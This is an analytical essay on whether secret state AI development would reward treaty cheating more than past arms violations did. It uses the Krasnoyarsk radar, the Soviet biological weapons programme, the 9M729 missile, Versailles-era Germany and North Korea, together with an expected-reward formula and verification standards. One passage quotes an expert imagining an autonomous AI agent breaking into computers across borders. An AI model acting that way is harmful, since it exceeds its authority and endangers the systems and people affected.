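# Would secret AI development reward a cheater more than secret weapons did?

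## How the reward for cheating on an arms agreement is measured

States have made arms control agreements to limit the weapons they build, test or keep, including several between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Some states have broken these agreements, usually by hiding a stockpile, a radar or some missiles. Governments and researchers now discuss whether states could limit the development of artificial intelligence in a similar way, and they disagree about how much a cheater would gain. Some writers argue that a hidden project could use AI to improve AI, so that a small lead would grow until no rival could catch up. Others answer that such a project would lack computing power, could not use its systems widely without revealing itself, and would probably be discovered. The terms for measuring a cheater's gain come from the older agreements.

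### Why a state breaks an agreement it signed

A violation, or cheating, means breaking an agreement's limits while claiming to keep them. A state that openly withdraws from a treaty or misreads a clause has not cheated in this sense. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, distinguishes unintentional noncompliance, which the parties can expect to settle once someone raises it, from intentional noncompliance, and gives North Korea and Iran as examples of the intentional kind.

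Deliberate cheating can make sense even for a state that wanted the agreement. The state wanted the other side's restraint, and it may do better still by keeping that while dropping its own. The agreement can make a violation more valuable. Fifty hidden missiles matter little when each side openly has a thousand, but they matter a great deal when the other side has scrapped all of its own. A government that suspects its rival of hiding weapons may also hide some as insurance.

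This reflects a concern with relative gains, meaning how much one state gains compared with its rival. Suppose a deal makes one country richer by 5 and its rival richer by 8. Both are better off, but a government that expects to confront the rival one day may refuse the deal because the rival gains 3 more. The same reasoning can lead a state to sign an agreement and then cheat on it.

Breakout means exceeding an agreement's limits fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A state can do this openly, by renouncing the treaty and quickly building on preparations it has already made, or it can do most of the work in secret and reveal the result once others can no longer stop it.

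### The four parts of the reward

To bring a deliberate violator back into line, the article in The Foreign Service Journal argues, the other parties have to show that noncompliance costs more than it brings in. They have to do so without knowing exactly how the violator judged its chance of being found out. That judgement, as the would-be cheater makes it, has four parts:

- The size of the advantage: what the finished violation would let the state do in a war or a crisis that it could not do before.
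- The time needed to complete it. A half-built radar or an untested missile is worth little.
- The chance of staying hidden until then.
- The cost if caught. This covers sanctions and lost trust, and also whatever the other side builds in reply.

For nuclear weapons, analysts could quantify the advantage gained by cheating. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, describes one method from the committee's report on START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. The committee used an exchange model, which calculates which forces would survive a nuclear attack, and ran it with and without violations. If the two results hardly differ, the violation gives the cheater hardly any advantage.

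The four parts combine in a short formula. Let A be the advantage, T the years needed, p the chance of staying hidden in any one year, and C the cost if caught. The chance of staying hidden to the end is then p multiplied by itself T times, or p^T, and

expected reward = p^T × A − (1 − p^T) × C.

Suppose a secret project would gain the cheater 100 units over its rival if it succeeded and lose it 50 units if it were discovered. The project takes four years and has an 80% chance of escaping notice each year, so the chance of finishing undetected is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The expected reward is a gain of 41 units minus a loss of 29.5 (59% of 50), or roughly 11 units. These numbers are invented, and the table varies them in small steps.

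| Case | Advantage | Years needed | Hidden in any one year | Hidden to the end | Cost if caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 4 | 80% | 41% | 50 | +11 |
| Advantage halved | 50 | 4 | 80% | 41% | 50 | −9 |
| Two more years needed | 100 | 6 | 80% | 26% | 50 | −11 |
| Worse concealment | 100 | 4 | 70% | 24% | 50 | −14 |
| Cost doubled | 100 | 4 | 80% | 41% | 100 | −18 |
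| Advantage ten times larger | 1,000 | 4 | 80% | 41% | 50 | +380 |
| Ten times larger, poor concealment | 1,000 | 4 | 50% | 6% | 50 | +16 |

A modest change in any one part turns a small reward into a loss, so treaty negotiators could hope to deter cheating without perfect inspections. The last two rows differ because the advantage is worth 1,000, which makes cheating worthwhile even if the project has only about one chance in sixteen of reaching the end unseen. Cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of staying hidden to the end exceeds C divided by (A + C). That threshold is one in three for the starting case and just under 5% when the advantage is ten times larger. To cancel the reward from the larger advantage at the original level of concealment, the other parties would have to threaten a cost of nearly 700 units. Writers who fear secret AI development most have something like these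 rows in mind, because they think it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

The formula assumes that discovery ends the project and that the other parties always impose the penalty. If they acted only half the time, and otherwise let the cheater finish and go unpunished, the expected reward in the starting case would rise from 11 to about 56. The formula also assumes that staying honest has a reward of zero. But a government convinced that its rival is cheating may expect to lose 30 units by staying honest, and would then prefer to cheat at an expected loss of 9. Inspections therefore reduce cheating by reassuring honest states as well as by deterring dishonest ones.

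### The standard Nitze set for the INF Treaty

Parties to arms control agreements have verified that others are complying through satellites and other intelligence collection, exchanges of data, and inspections on the ground. The Foreign Service Journal notes that inspections are limited because a sovereign state has to consent to every element of them, and each one covers a single place at a single time. How much verification is enough became a central question in 1988, when the US Senate held hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-based missiles of that class.

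Later debates have relied on a definition of effective verification from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's chief arms control adviser. Nitze told senators that verification is effective if a party that goes "beyond the limits of the treaty in any militarily significant way" would be caught "in time to respond effectively", so that the United States could keep it from profiting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the definition in its 1992 report on START, and Hafemeister reproduces the wording.

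A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change what a state could achieve in a war or crisis, so the standard allows small undetected breaches. The words "in time" mean that the deadline for detection depends on how long the cheater's project takes. Detection is also useless under the standard unless a response can take the benefit away, so the standard tests the whole reward for cheating, not just the work of inspectors.

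According to Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, Nitze told the committee that no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles in a country as large as the Soviet Union. But he said that a secret force big enough to matter would come "only at great cost and risk", and that its reliability would fall steadily, because without flight tests Soviet commanders would come to doubt their own weapons. The CIA's deputy director made the same case in more detail in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, saying that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops on them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. He added that only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal offered hope of a guarantee, and that Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access on American soil.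 The former CIA director William Colby conceded that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but thought an effective force impossible to conceal, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

Senator Jesse Helms, the INF Treaty's leading opponent, cited intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they had declared. According to Belcher, Nitze replied that estimates varied and that the Soviet figures were generally within their range. Even if Helms was right, his opponents could still argue that the extra missiles would lose value every year they went untested. The argument for the treaty therefore depended on missiles' need for testing as much as on the inspectors, and a similar argument for an agreement on another technology would need a comparable technical fact about that technology.

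Later officials and critics tightened the test. According to Hafemeister, when START was up for ratification in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate danger. In 2009 The Foreign Service Journal described an agreement as effectively verifiable if it met three conditions: the ability to detect and confirm prohibited activity exceeds the other side's ability to thwart it, the treaty meets the country's needs given the parties' record and the consequences of a violation, and remedies exist that can reverse the damage in time. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes a worst case that includes little ability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating, made worse if people wrongly believe that the verification works.

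The weak point may be what happens after detection. George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment wrote about a world without nuclear weapons, where a small hidden arsenal would matter most. In *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), they argued that enforcement is both harder and more important than verification. In the formula, enforcement determines whether a caught cheater actually faces the penalty C.

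Governments have seldom publicly calculated the reward for cheating. In 1992 the Senate required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The March 1993 report covered the INF Treaty's net effect in about a fifth of a page, and the executive branch had dropped the words "military significance" from the title. Hafemeister calls the report poor scholarship. He had helped to frame the requirement, so he was hardly neutral, but the page counts support his criticism.

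### What an AI agreement would have to limit

In the AI case, the cheater would run a covert project, which is a state-backed effort to develop AI beyond agreed limits while hiding it from the other parties.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and is often measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Developers can rent chips instead of owning them. Chinese companies have rented them from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* (2026).

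Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more capability from the same compute. If researchers find a way to train a system with half the compute, 10,000 chips can do what took 20,000 before. The finding may fit in a short document, which satellites will not detect.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If a hidden AI system could improve its successors this way, the advantage in the formula might grow while the project stayed secret. Hidden missiles do not design their successors, and Nitze could count on the missiles getting worse with age.

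The advantage gained by cheating is harder to measure for AI than it was for missiles. Analysts can count warheads with an exchange model, but they have no settled way to measure the military value of a more capable AI system.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the development of AI. President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and have agreed to talk about AI but set no limits on it.

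After the Beijing summit in May, Chinese officials said that China and the US would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little had come of it by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the Washington summit later that month, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", its name for the talks, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

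The incident channel is for accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit were close to the most the two countries could achieve, since China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

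Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

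Competition over compute intensified in the same weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing called the curbs on rented chips "economic coercion", according to WPXI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

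*Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report by Mediafax that draws on Reuters, lists deadlines for the American companies that signed a White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They are to appoint an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments are between the companies and their own government, and give China no means of checking anything.

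David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejects a bargain with China because he thinks nobody could police it. He said on Fox News in September that, unlike with Soviet nuclear weapons, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and that slowing down would "hand the whole ball game to China". The Associated Press, which reported the remarks, also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes for an eventual joint "speed limit" on AI progress but expects it to be very difficult to get. Nitze admitted that he could not verify every missile either, so Sacks's objection has force only if he means that a militarily significant violation would go unnoticed until too late. Researchers have proposed ways of checking an AI agreement, and these would have to detect such a violation in time.

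## Violations that gained the cheater little

The best evidence that cheating gains little comes from the Soviet Union and later Russia, which broke three arms control treaties with large, expensive projects: a radar, a biological weapons programme and a cruise missile. Soviet or Russian leaders eventually admitted the first two violations. Russia has consistently denied the third, but the Obama and Trump administrations both found a violation, and the NATO allies that saw the American evidence agreed.

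### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, and barred both from defending their whole territory. It also restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each country could build such radars to warn of an attack, but only on the edge of its territory and facing outward. A radar deep inland could track warheads as they crossed the country and guide interceptors towards them, a job known as battle management.

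In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new series of warning radars, including one near Yeniseysk, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk (Podvig, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, 2002). Radars of this family had a receiving antenna 80 metres square and a separate transmitter up to 1.5 km away. The Yeniseysk site was more than 465 miles (about 750 km) from the nearest border, and its antenna looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

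Moscow wanted a warning radar to cover the approach from the northeast. A legal site would have been somewhere like Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure for builders to rely on. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They wrote that the defence minister and the General Staff chose the site that broke the treaty, mainly to save money.

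The structure was too large to hide from satellites, so Moscow hid its purpose and described it as a space-tracking station. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983, about four years after the project's approval. Three members of the US Congress visited the unfinished station in 1987. They found that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for space tracking. They also largely agreed that it was unsuitable for battle management.

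American officials disagreed about how much the radar could add to a missile defence. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence, and the Pentagon stressed how long they take to build. Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would direct interceptors. But his colleague Robert Gates called such radars "potentially quite vulnerable", according to Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. An attacker could strike them directly or blind them with the effects of nuclear explosions, and Gates questioned whether a defence that relied on a few of them would be worth having. Podvig and Woolf argue that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so the United States needed no military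 response to deny Moscow the benefit. The violation was therefore not militarily significant by Nitze's standard.

Moscow built the radar for early warning, and it would have been useful for that. Gertz, in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (1985), reported on a secret American assessment that the radar would fill the last gap in Soviet coverage. Podvig thinks the gap mattered little. The only American missiles that could exploit it were C-4s on submarines in the Pacific, and these were unlikely to be used in a first strike because they could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia filled the gap with a new northeast-facing radar less than 100 km from the old site, as Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) describes. The new radar did not enter full service until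 December 2017, so Moscow had evidently been able to tolerate the gap for decades.

The Krasnoyarsk violation hurt Moscow politically much more than it helped militarily. Washington told Moscow that it would conclude no further strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected the violation (Ford 2020, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). After talks in Geneva broke up in August 1988, American officials also considered declaring a material breach, which would have given them legal grounds to abandon the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The violation also strengthened the case for the Strategic Defense Initiative, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. That initiative, President Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile defence, was the American programme that Moscow most wanted to stop.

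Soviet leaders tried to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for American concessions. In November 1987, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, suggested a longer freeze on construction if the Americans froze work on their own radar in Britain and agreed to talks. As a last resort, they would dismantle the station's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The most plausible solution in the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was more modest, with the Soviets dismantling the radar and salvaging some of their investment for other uses.

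Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had openly violated the treaty. He said it had cost "millions and millions of rubles" and that taking it down would cost more. He also implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about it.

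### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A British draft had included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. Inspectors therefore had no right to enter a suspect laboratory.

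The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using pathogens found in nature. It began a second programme at about the time it signed the convention, using the new techniques of genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the party leadership would pay for no medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's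 most influential advocate.

Soviet security officers also told the scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. The Soviet programme therefore served partly to fund biology and partly as insurance against the supposed American programme.

Zilinskas considers the Soviet biological weapons programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world. Its nominally civilian branch, Biopreparat, had five main institutes and plants and about 40 other facilities, and the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Agriculture had facilities of their own. Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia employed 4,200 people, of whom about 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Officials told the rest that they were doing civilian research or developing defences.

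The programme stayed hidden far longer than the radar, although outsiders had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. In 1984, as Ford recounts, the US government formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme. But Western governments had no senior insider's account until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected and described the work to British and American intelligence officers. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet government in May 1990, and the first visits to Soviet sites took place in 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, ordered the programme to stop and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. It had continued for 17 years after the convention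 took effect, and for about 20 after the Soviet Union signed it.

Punishment was light. The British and American governments raised the violation privately and did not press harder, partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev and later Yeltsin. Under the formula for a cheater's reward, the Soviet Union had a good chance of staying hidden and faced a small penalty if caught, so it should have profited if the weapons had been worth much. The most likely explanation for its small gain is that the weapons brought little advantage.

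A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence chief, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an aggressor that used them first. The civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion because it wanted the world to think only capitalist states had such weapons. After 1975 a similar warning would have amounted to admitting a violation. Soviet diplomats could not use the stockpile to win concessions, and each official denial made a later threat harder to deliver.

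The Soviet armed forces may not have valued the biological weapons programme much either. Zilinskas thinks that by the 1960s most top defence officials saw nuclear weapons as far superior to biological ones. He also cites two volumes of research from the early 1990s, based on interviews with former Soviet planners and analysts, that never use the words "biology" or "biological". This omission is weak evidence, since few officers knew about the programme and those who did had reasons not to mention it.

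The costly new research also contributed little to the weapons. Soviet plants produced and stockpiled only older, natural agents. Engineered strains were not ready until about 1990, when the Soviet state was close to collapse. The Soviets started work on a biological warhead for a long-range missile but never finished it, so they could deliver the agents only by bombs and aircraft spray tanks.

### The 9M729 missile

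The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which gave Russia a way to cheat. Podvig and Woolf explain that a country could lawfully test a sea-launched or air-launched missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher on land, but could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile ground launcher. American officials concluded that Russia had broken this rule with the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia apparently replied that the missile it had flown over the longer distance was a different one.

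Ford, who was a senior State Department official when he wrote, dates the covert development to the mid-2000s and the first flight tests to 2008. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. It confronted Russia in May 2013, about five years after the first flight, and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia kept working on the missile, moved to full-scale production and then deployed what Ford describes only as "multiple battalions". The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

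The missile added little to the reach of the Russian armed forces, because their ships and aircraft could already legally carry cruise missiles of that range. A truck-mounted launcher is still useful, because it is easy to move and hide, and it frees ships and bombers for other work. The missile may have been most useful in Asia. Krepon quotes the former Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who wrote that the medium-range missiles Gorbachev gave up there had been part of Soviet defences against China and American bases. China never joined the treaty, so it could build as many such missiles as it liked.

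Of the three violations, this one is the weakest evidence that cheating gains little. Russia did much of the work, including full-scale production and deployment, after the Americans had discovered the project. It is also unclear whether the end of the treaty was a punishment. Ford writes that by 2004 Russia was already open about wanting to change or end it. Krepon, who calls his view speculative, suggests that the generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away, and adds that the American withdrawal let Moscow share the blame.

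Russia still lost the treaty's protection against American ground-launched missiles in Europe and Asia. According to Podvig and Woolf, some Obama administration officials also recognised that no new arms control initiative would win enough support at home while the dispute lasted. Both Russia's gains and its losses seem to have been modest.

### Why the gains had a ceiling

By the end of the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had well over 20,000 nuclear weapons. The 300 undeclared missiles that Senator Helms worried about would have added less than 5% to the Soviet total, even with three warheads each, and could not have protected the Soviet Union from retaliation. A missile defence would have had to be nearly perfect to change the outcome of a war, because a few hundred warheads getting through would have killed most of a superpower's urban population. Building such a defence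 would have taken far more than one radar in Siberia.

Podvig and Woolf point out that some of the treaties did little to reduce nuclear forces and often approved what the two countries would have built anyway. Exceeding such limits would probably have brought little military benefit.

A dispute that never became public suggests that American officials sometimes thought the same way. START restricted the number of warheads on existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. This let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have, and Podvig and Woolf think one could call it a militarily significant violation. Washington apparently chose not to object. Negotiators agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red-painted box so that inspectors could distinguish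 it from the Topol-M. American officials would probably have been more concerned if they had expected a few hundred warheads to upset the balance.

This part of the explanation depends on the size of each side's existing arsenal. The INF Treaty and START made deep cuts, and a hidden weapon matters more when the remaining forces are smaller. Germany between the world wars, and later Iraq and North Korea, had no large arsenals, so a successful violation could change their position far more.

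Secrecy also reduces a weapon's value, as Nitze argued about missiles that could not be flight-tested. The 9M729 partly avoided that problem because Russia could present its long-range flights as tests of a permitted missile, but those flights gave American analysts their evidence of the violation. A state that wants to threaten a rival with a hidden weapon also has to reveal it, and the rival can then respond. If the state waits for a crisis to reveal the weapon, it has to persuade the rival at short notice that a weapon nobody has seen will work.

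Finally, existing weapons do not help produce more weapons. Suppose a secret factory makes 50 missiles a year and the rival discovers it after four years, when it has made 200. If the rival then opens an identical factory, it stays 200 missiles behind for as long as both factories keep running. If it opens two, it catches up in four years. The cheater's lead grows only in proportion to the delay in discovery, and a rival with more money can close it.

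The biological programme came closest to being an exception, since research accumulates and a small sample of bacteria can be grown into a large one. But making weapons from them also takes fermenters, filling lines, bombs and aircraft, all of which have to be built. After two decades of research, the stockpile still contained only the older agents.

### The war that never came

These judgements rely on knowing that the Soviet Union and NATO never fought. A government deciding whether to build a weapon has to consider that it may be worthless in peacetime but decisive in war. Suppose a hidden weapon would be worth 1,000 units in a major war and nothing otherwise. If the chance of such a war is one in ten, the weapon has an expected value of 100 units when the government decides, even though nine times out of ten it will look like a waste of money afterwards.

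The Soviet biological programme fits this description better than the radar or the missile does. The United States had finished destroying its stocks in the early 1970s, and Soviet scientists were trying to produce strains that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, which might have left troops and civilians with little protection. The Soviet Union also kept plants in reserve to produce agents in a war, which is hard to explain unless somebody expected to use the agents.

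The General Staff also had in mind a possible war for which its nuclear weapons were poorly suited. In the summer of 1966, according to Zilinskas, an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the Soviet border to support their country's territorial claims. Nuclear weapons might have been an inefficient response to incursions at many points along a 4,300-kilometre frontier, and using them carried serious political risks. A government in that position might understandably want another option, though Zilinskas doesn't claim that the generals planned to use disease instead.

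The objection is weaker if the enemy was NATO. A biological attack on NATO cities would have risked nuclear retaliation, and Soviet missiles could already do comparable damage within an hour. Disease takes days to disable an army and can spread to the attacker's own troops. These arguments are weaker for an attack on a country with few nuclear weapons, such as China around 1970, or for one that nobody could trace. The programme is therefore good evidence that a secret weapon brings little in peacetime, but much poorer evidence about its value in war. Moscow still keeps the programme's documents classified, and historians do not know which enemy the Ministry of Defence had in mind.

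## Violations that gained the cheater a great deal

Germany between the world wars and North Korea since the 1990s gained far more by cheating than the Soviet Union did with its radar or its biological weapons. Both were weak when they began and ended up with forces that greatly changed what they could threaten. Iraq tried much the same thing as North Korea and lost everything it had built.

### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

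The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000 and banned German tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, military aircraft and submarines. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Allied inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. This was close to unlimited access, which the CIA's deputy director described in 1988 as the only hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles.

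The inspections worked badly. The Allies required Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate its disarmament, and the committee's first head was a Prussian general who strongly opposed the treaty. Liaison officers blocked or delayed inspectors, often on the pretext of safety, and the Germans almost always knew about "surprise" visits in advance. For most of 1923 Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors because France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland.

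The German army moved much of its forbidden work abroad. Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations in 1922, and their armies began to cooperate in secret. In 1925 the Germans leased an airfield at Lipetsk, about 500 km southeast of Moscow, where they trained aircrews and nearly all the German aircraft makers tested prototypes. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years, according to the historian Ian Johnson's War on the Rocks article *Sowing the Wind*. The two armies also ran a tank school at Kazan and experimented with poison gas at two other sites. German commanders concluded from the experiments that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning, so the research probably also kept Germany from wasting some money.

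Koch and colleagues describe how firms developed and built German-designed submarines in the Netherlands, and later in Japan, Spain, Finland and Turkey. Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans conduct the sea trials, which gave German sailors experience with a type of vessel their navy could not own. Smugglers later brought frames and parts into the naval base at Kiel, where 12 submarines were awaiting assembly by 1934. Some of the work abroad may not strictly have been cheating, because the treaty did not explicitly stop German-owned firms from making arms in other countries, but bringing the parts into Germany broke the treaty.

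### How much the secret work contributed

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and tripled the size of the army within two years. In March 1935 he renounced the treaty's military limits, brought back conscription and announced an army of 500,000 men. By 1939 the armed forces had nearly four million men and thousands of modern tanks and aircraft, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*.

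Johnson, whose research the university was describing, gives the secret work most of the credit. "Without these bases, Germany wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all," he said. This is probably too strong. Even if every man in the army of 1933 was still serving in 1939, more than 97% of the force had joined under Hitler. The Messerschmitt 109 fighter and the Junkers 87 dive bomber, two of Germany's main aircraft at the start of the war, first flew in 1935, after the Lipetsk base had closed. Germany also had a large industrial economy and arms firms with foreign subsidiaries. Koch and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together the violations laid the foundations for rearmament.

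Years of secret rearmament gave Germany people and ideas it could not have bought quickly. It had pilots who had flown modern aircraft, officers who had commanded tanks, and engineers who had already worked through their first mistakes. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* adds that by 1932 the army had plans ready to expand rapidly to 21 divisions.

The number of years this saved is uncertain, but an invented example shows how a small trained group can matter. Suppose each flying instructor trains two more instructors a year, so the total triples annually. A country that starts with 1,000 instructors has 27,000 after three years. A country that starts with 100 has 2,700 by then and needs about two more years to reach 27,000. The gap grows from 900 instructors to 24,300 over the three years, while the second country stays about two years behind. The growth ends when a country runs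 out of aircraft, recruits or money.

Some writers fear that a hidden AI project could gain a secret lead that grows. Germany's violation is the closest case among the older arms agreements, but Germany was not ahead of its rivals in 1933. Britain and France could legally own everything that Germany had to hide, and the secret work only kept it from falling too far behind. The work was cheap because the army paid for prototypes and small training schools instead of whole fleets.

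Germany pulled ahead later, through spending that its rivals knew about. Johnson writes that Paris and London knew roughly how fast Germany was rearming. France nevertheless cut its army by 10% in 1933 and took no serious defence measures until 1936. In Britain the finance minister, Neville Chamberlain, ordered cuts to an already low defence budget. A two-year head start would have been worth much less if Britain and France had begun to rearm when Hitler did.

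The Allies also had plenty of warning about the secret work. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that Soviet Russia was shipping munitions to the German army, and the scandal brought down the German government. The Allies imposed no penalty, and a month later they withdrew their inspectors, partly because Britain wanted better relations with Germany. In their final report, the inspectors wrote that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". But threats had worked earlier in the decade, when Britain and France acted together. In 1921, for example, a new German government accepted their disarmament terms after the two countries threatened to occupy the Ruhr.

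After the inspectors left, secrecy also kept the Allies from judging how strong Germany was. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had demilitarised. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that French or British troops would quickly have forced the Germans out. But the French chief of staff told his government that the German army was already the strongest in Europe, and that France would need about a year to prepare a response. Hitler therefore succeeded in the Rhineland partly because France overestimated the German army.

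### North Korea and Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the others use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure but put off inspections until 1992.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms. Chemists can estimate when plutonium was separated from used reactor fuel because one of its forms slowly decays into americium. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once, and American intelligence agencies later judged that it might have enough for one or two bombs. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites that could have settled the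 matter. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect.

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for energy supplies and economic benefits from the United States and its partners. While inspectors watched those plants, it secretly pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Enrichment can be done with centrifuges in fairly ordinary buildings, which are much harder to spot than a reactor. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States learned of the programme. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT, claiming that only one day remained on its earlier withdrawal notice. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and a second in May 2009.

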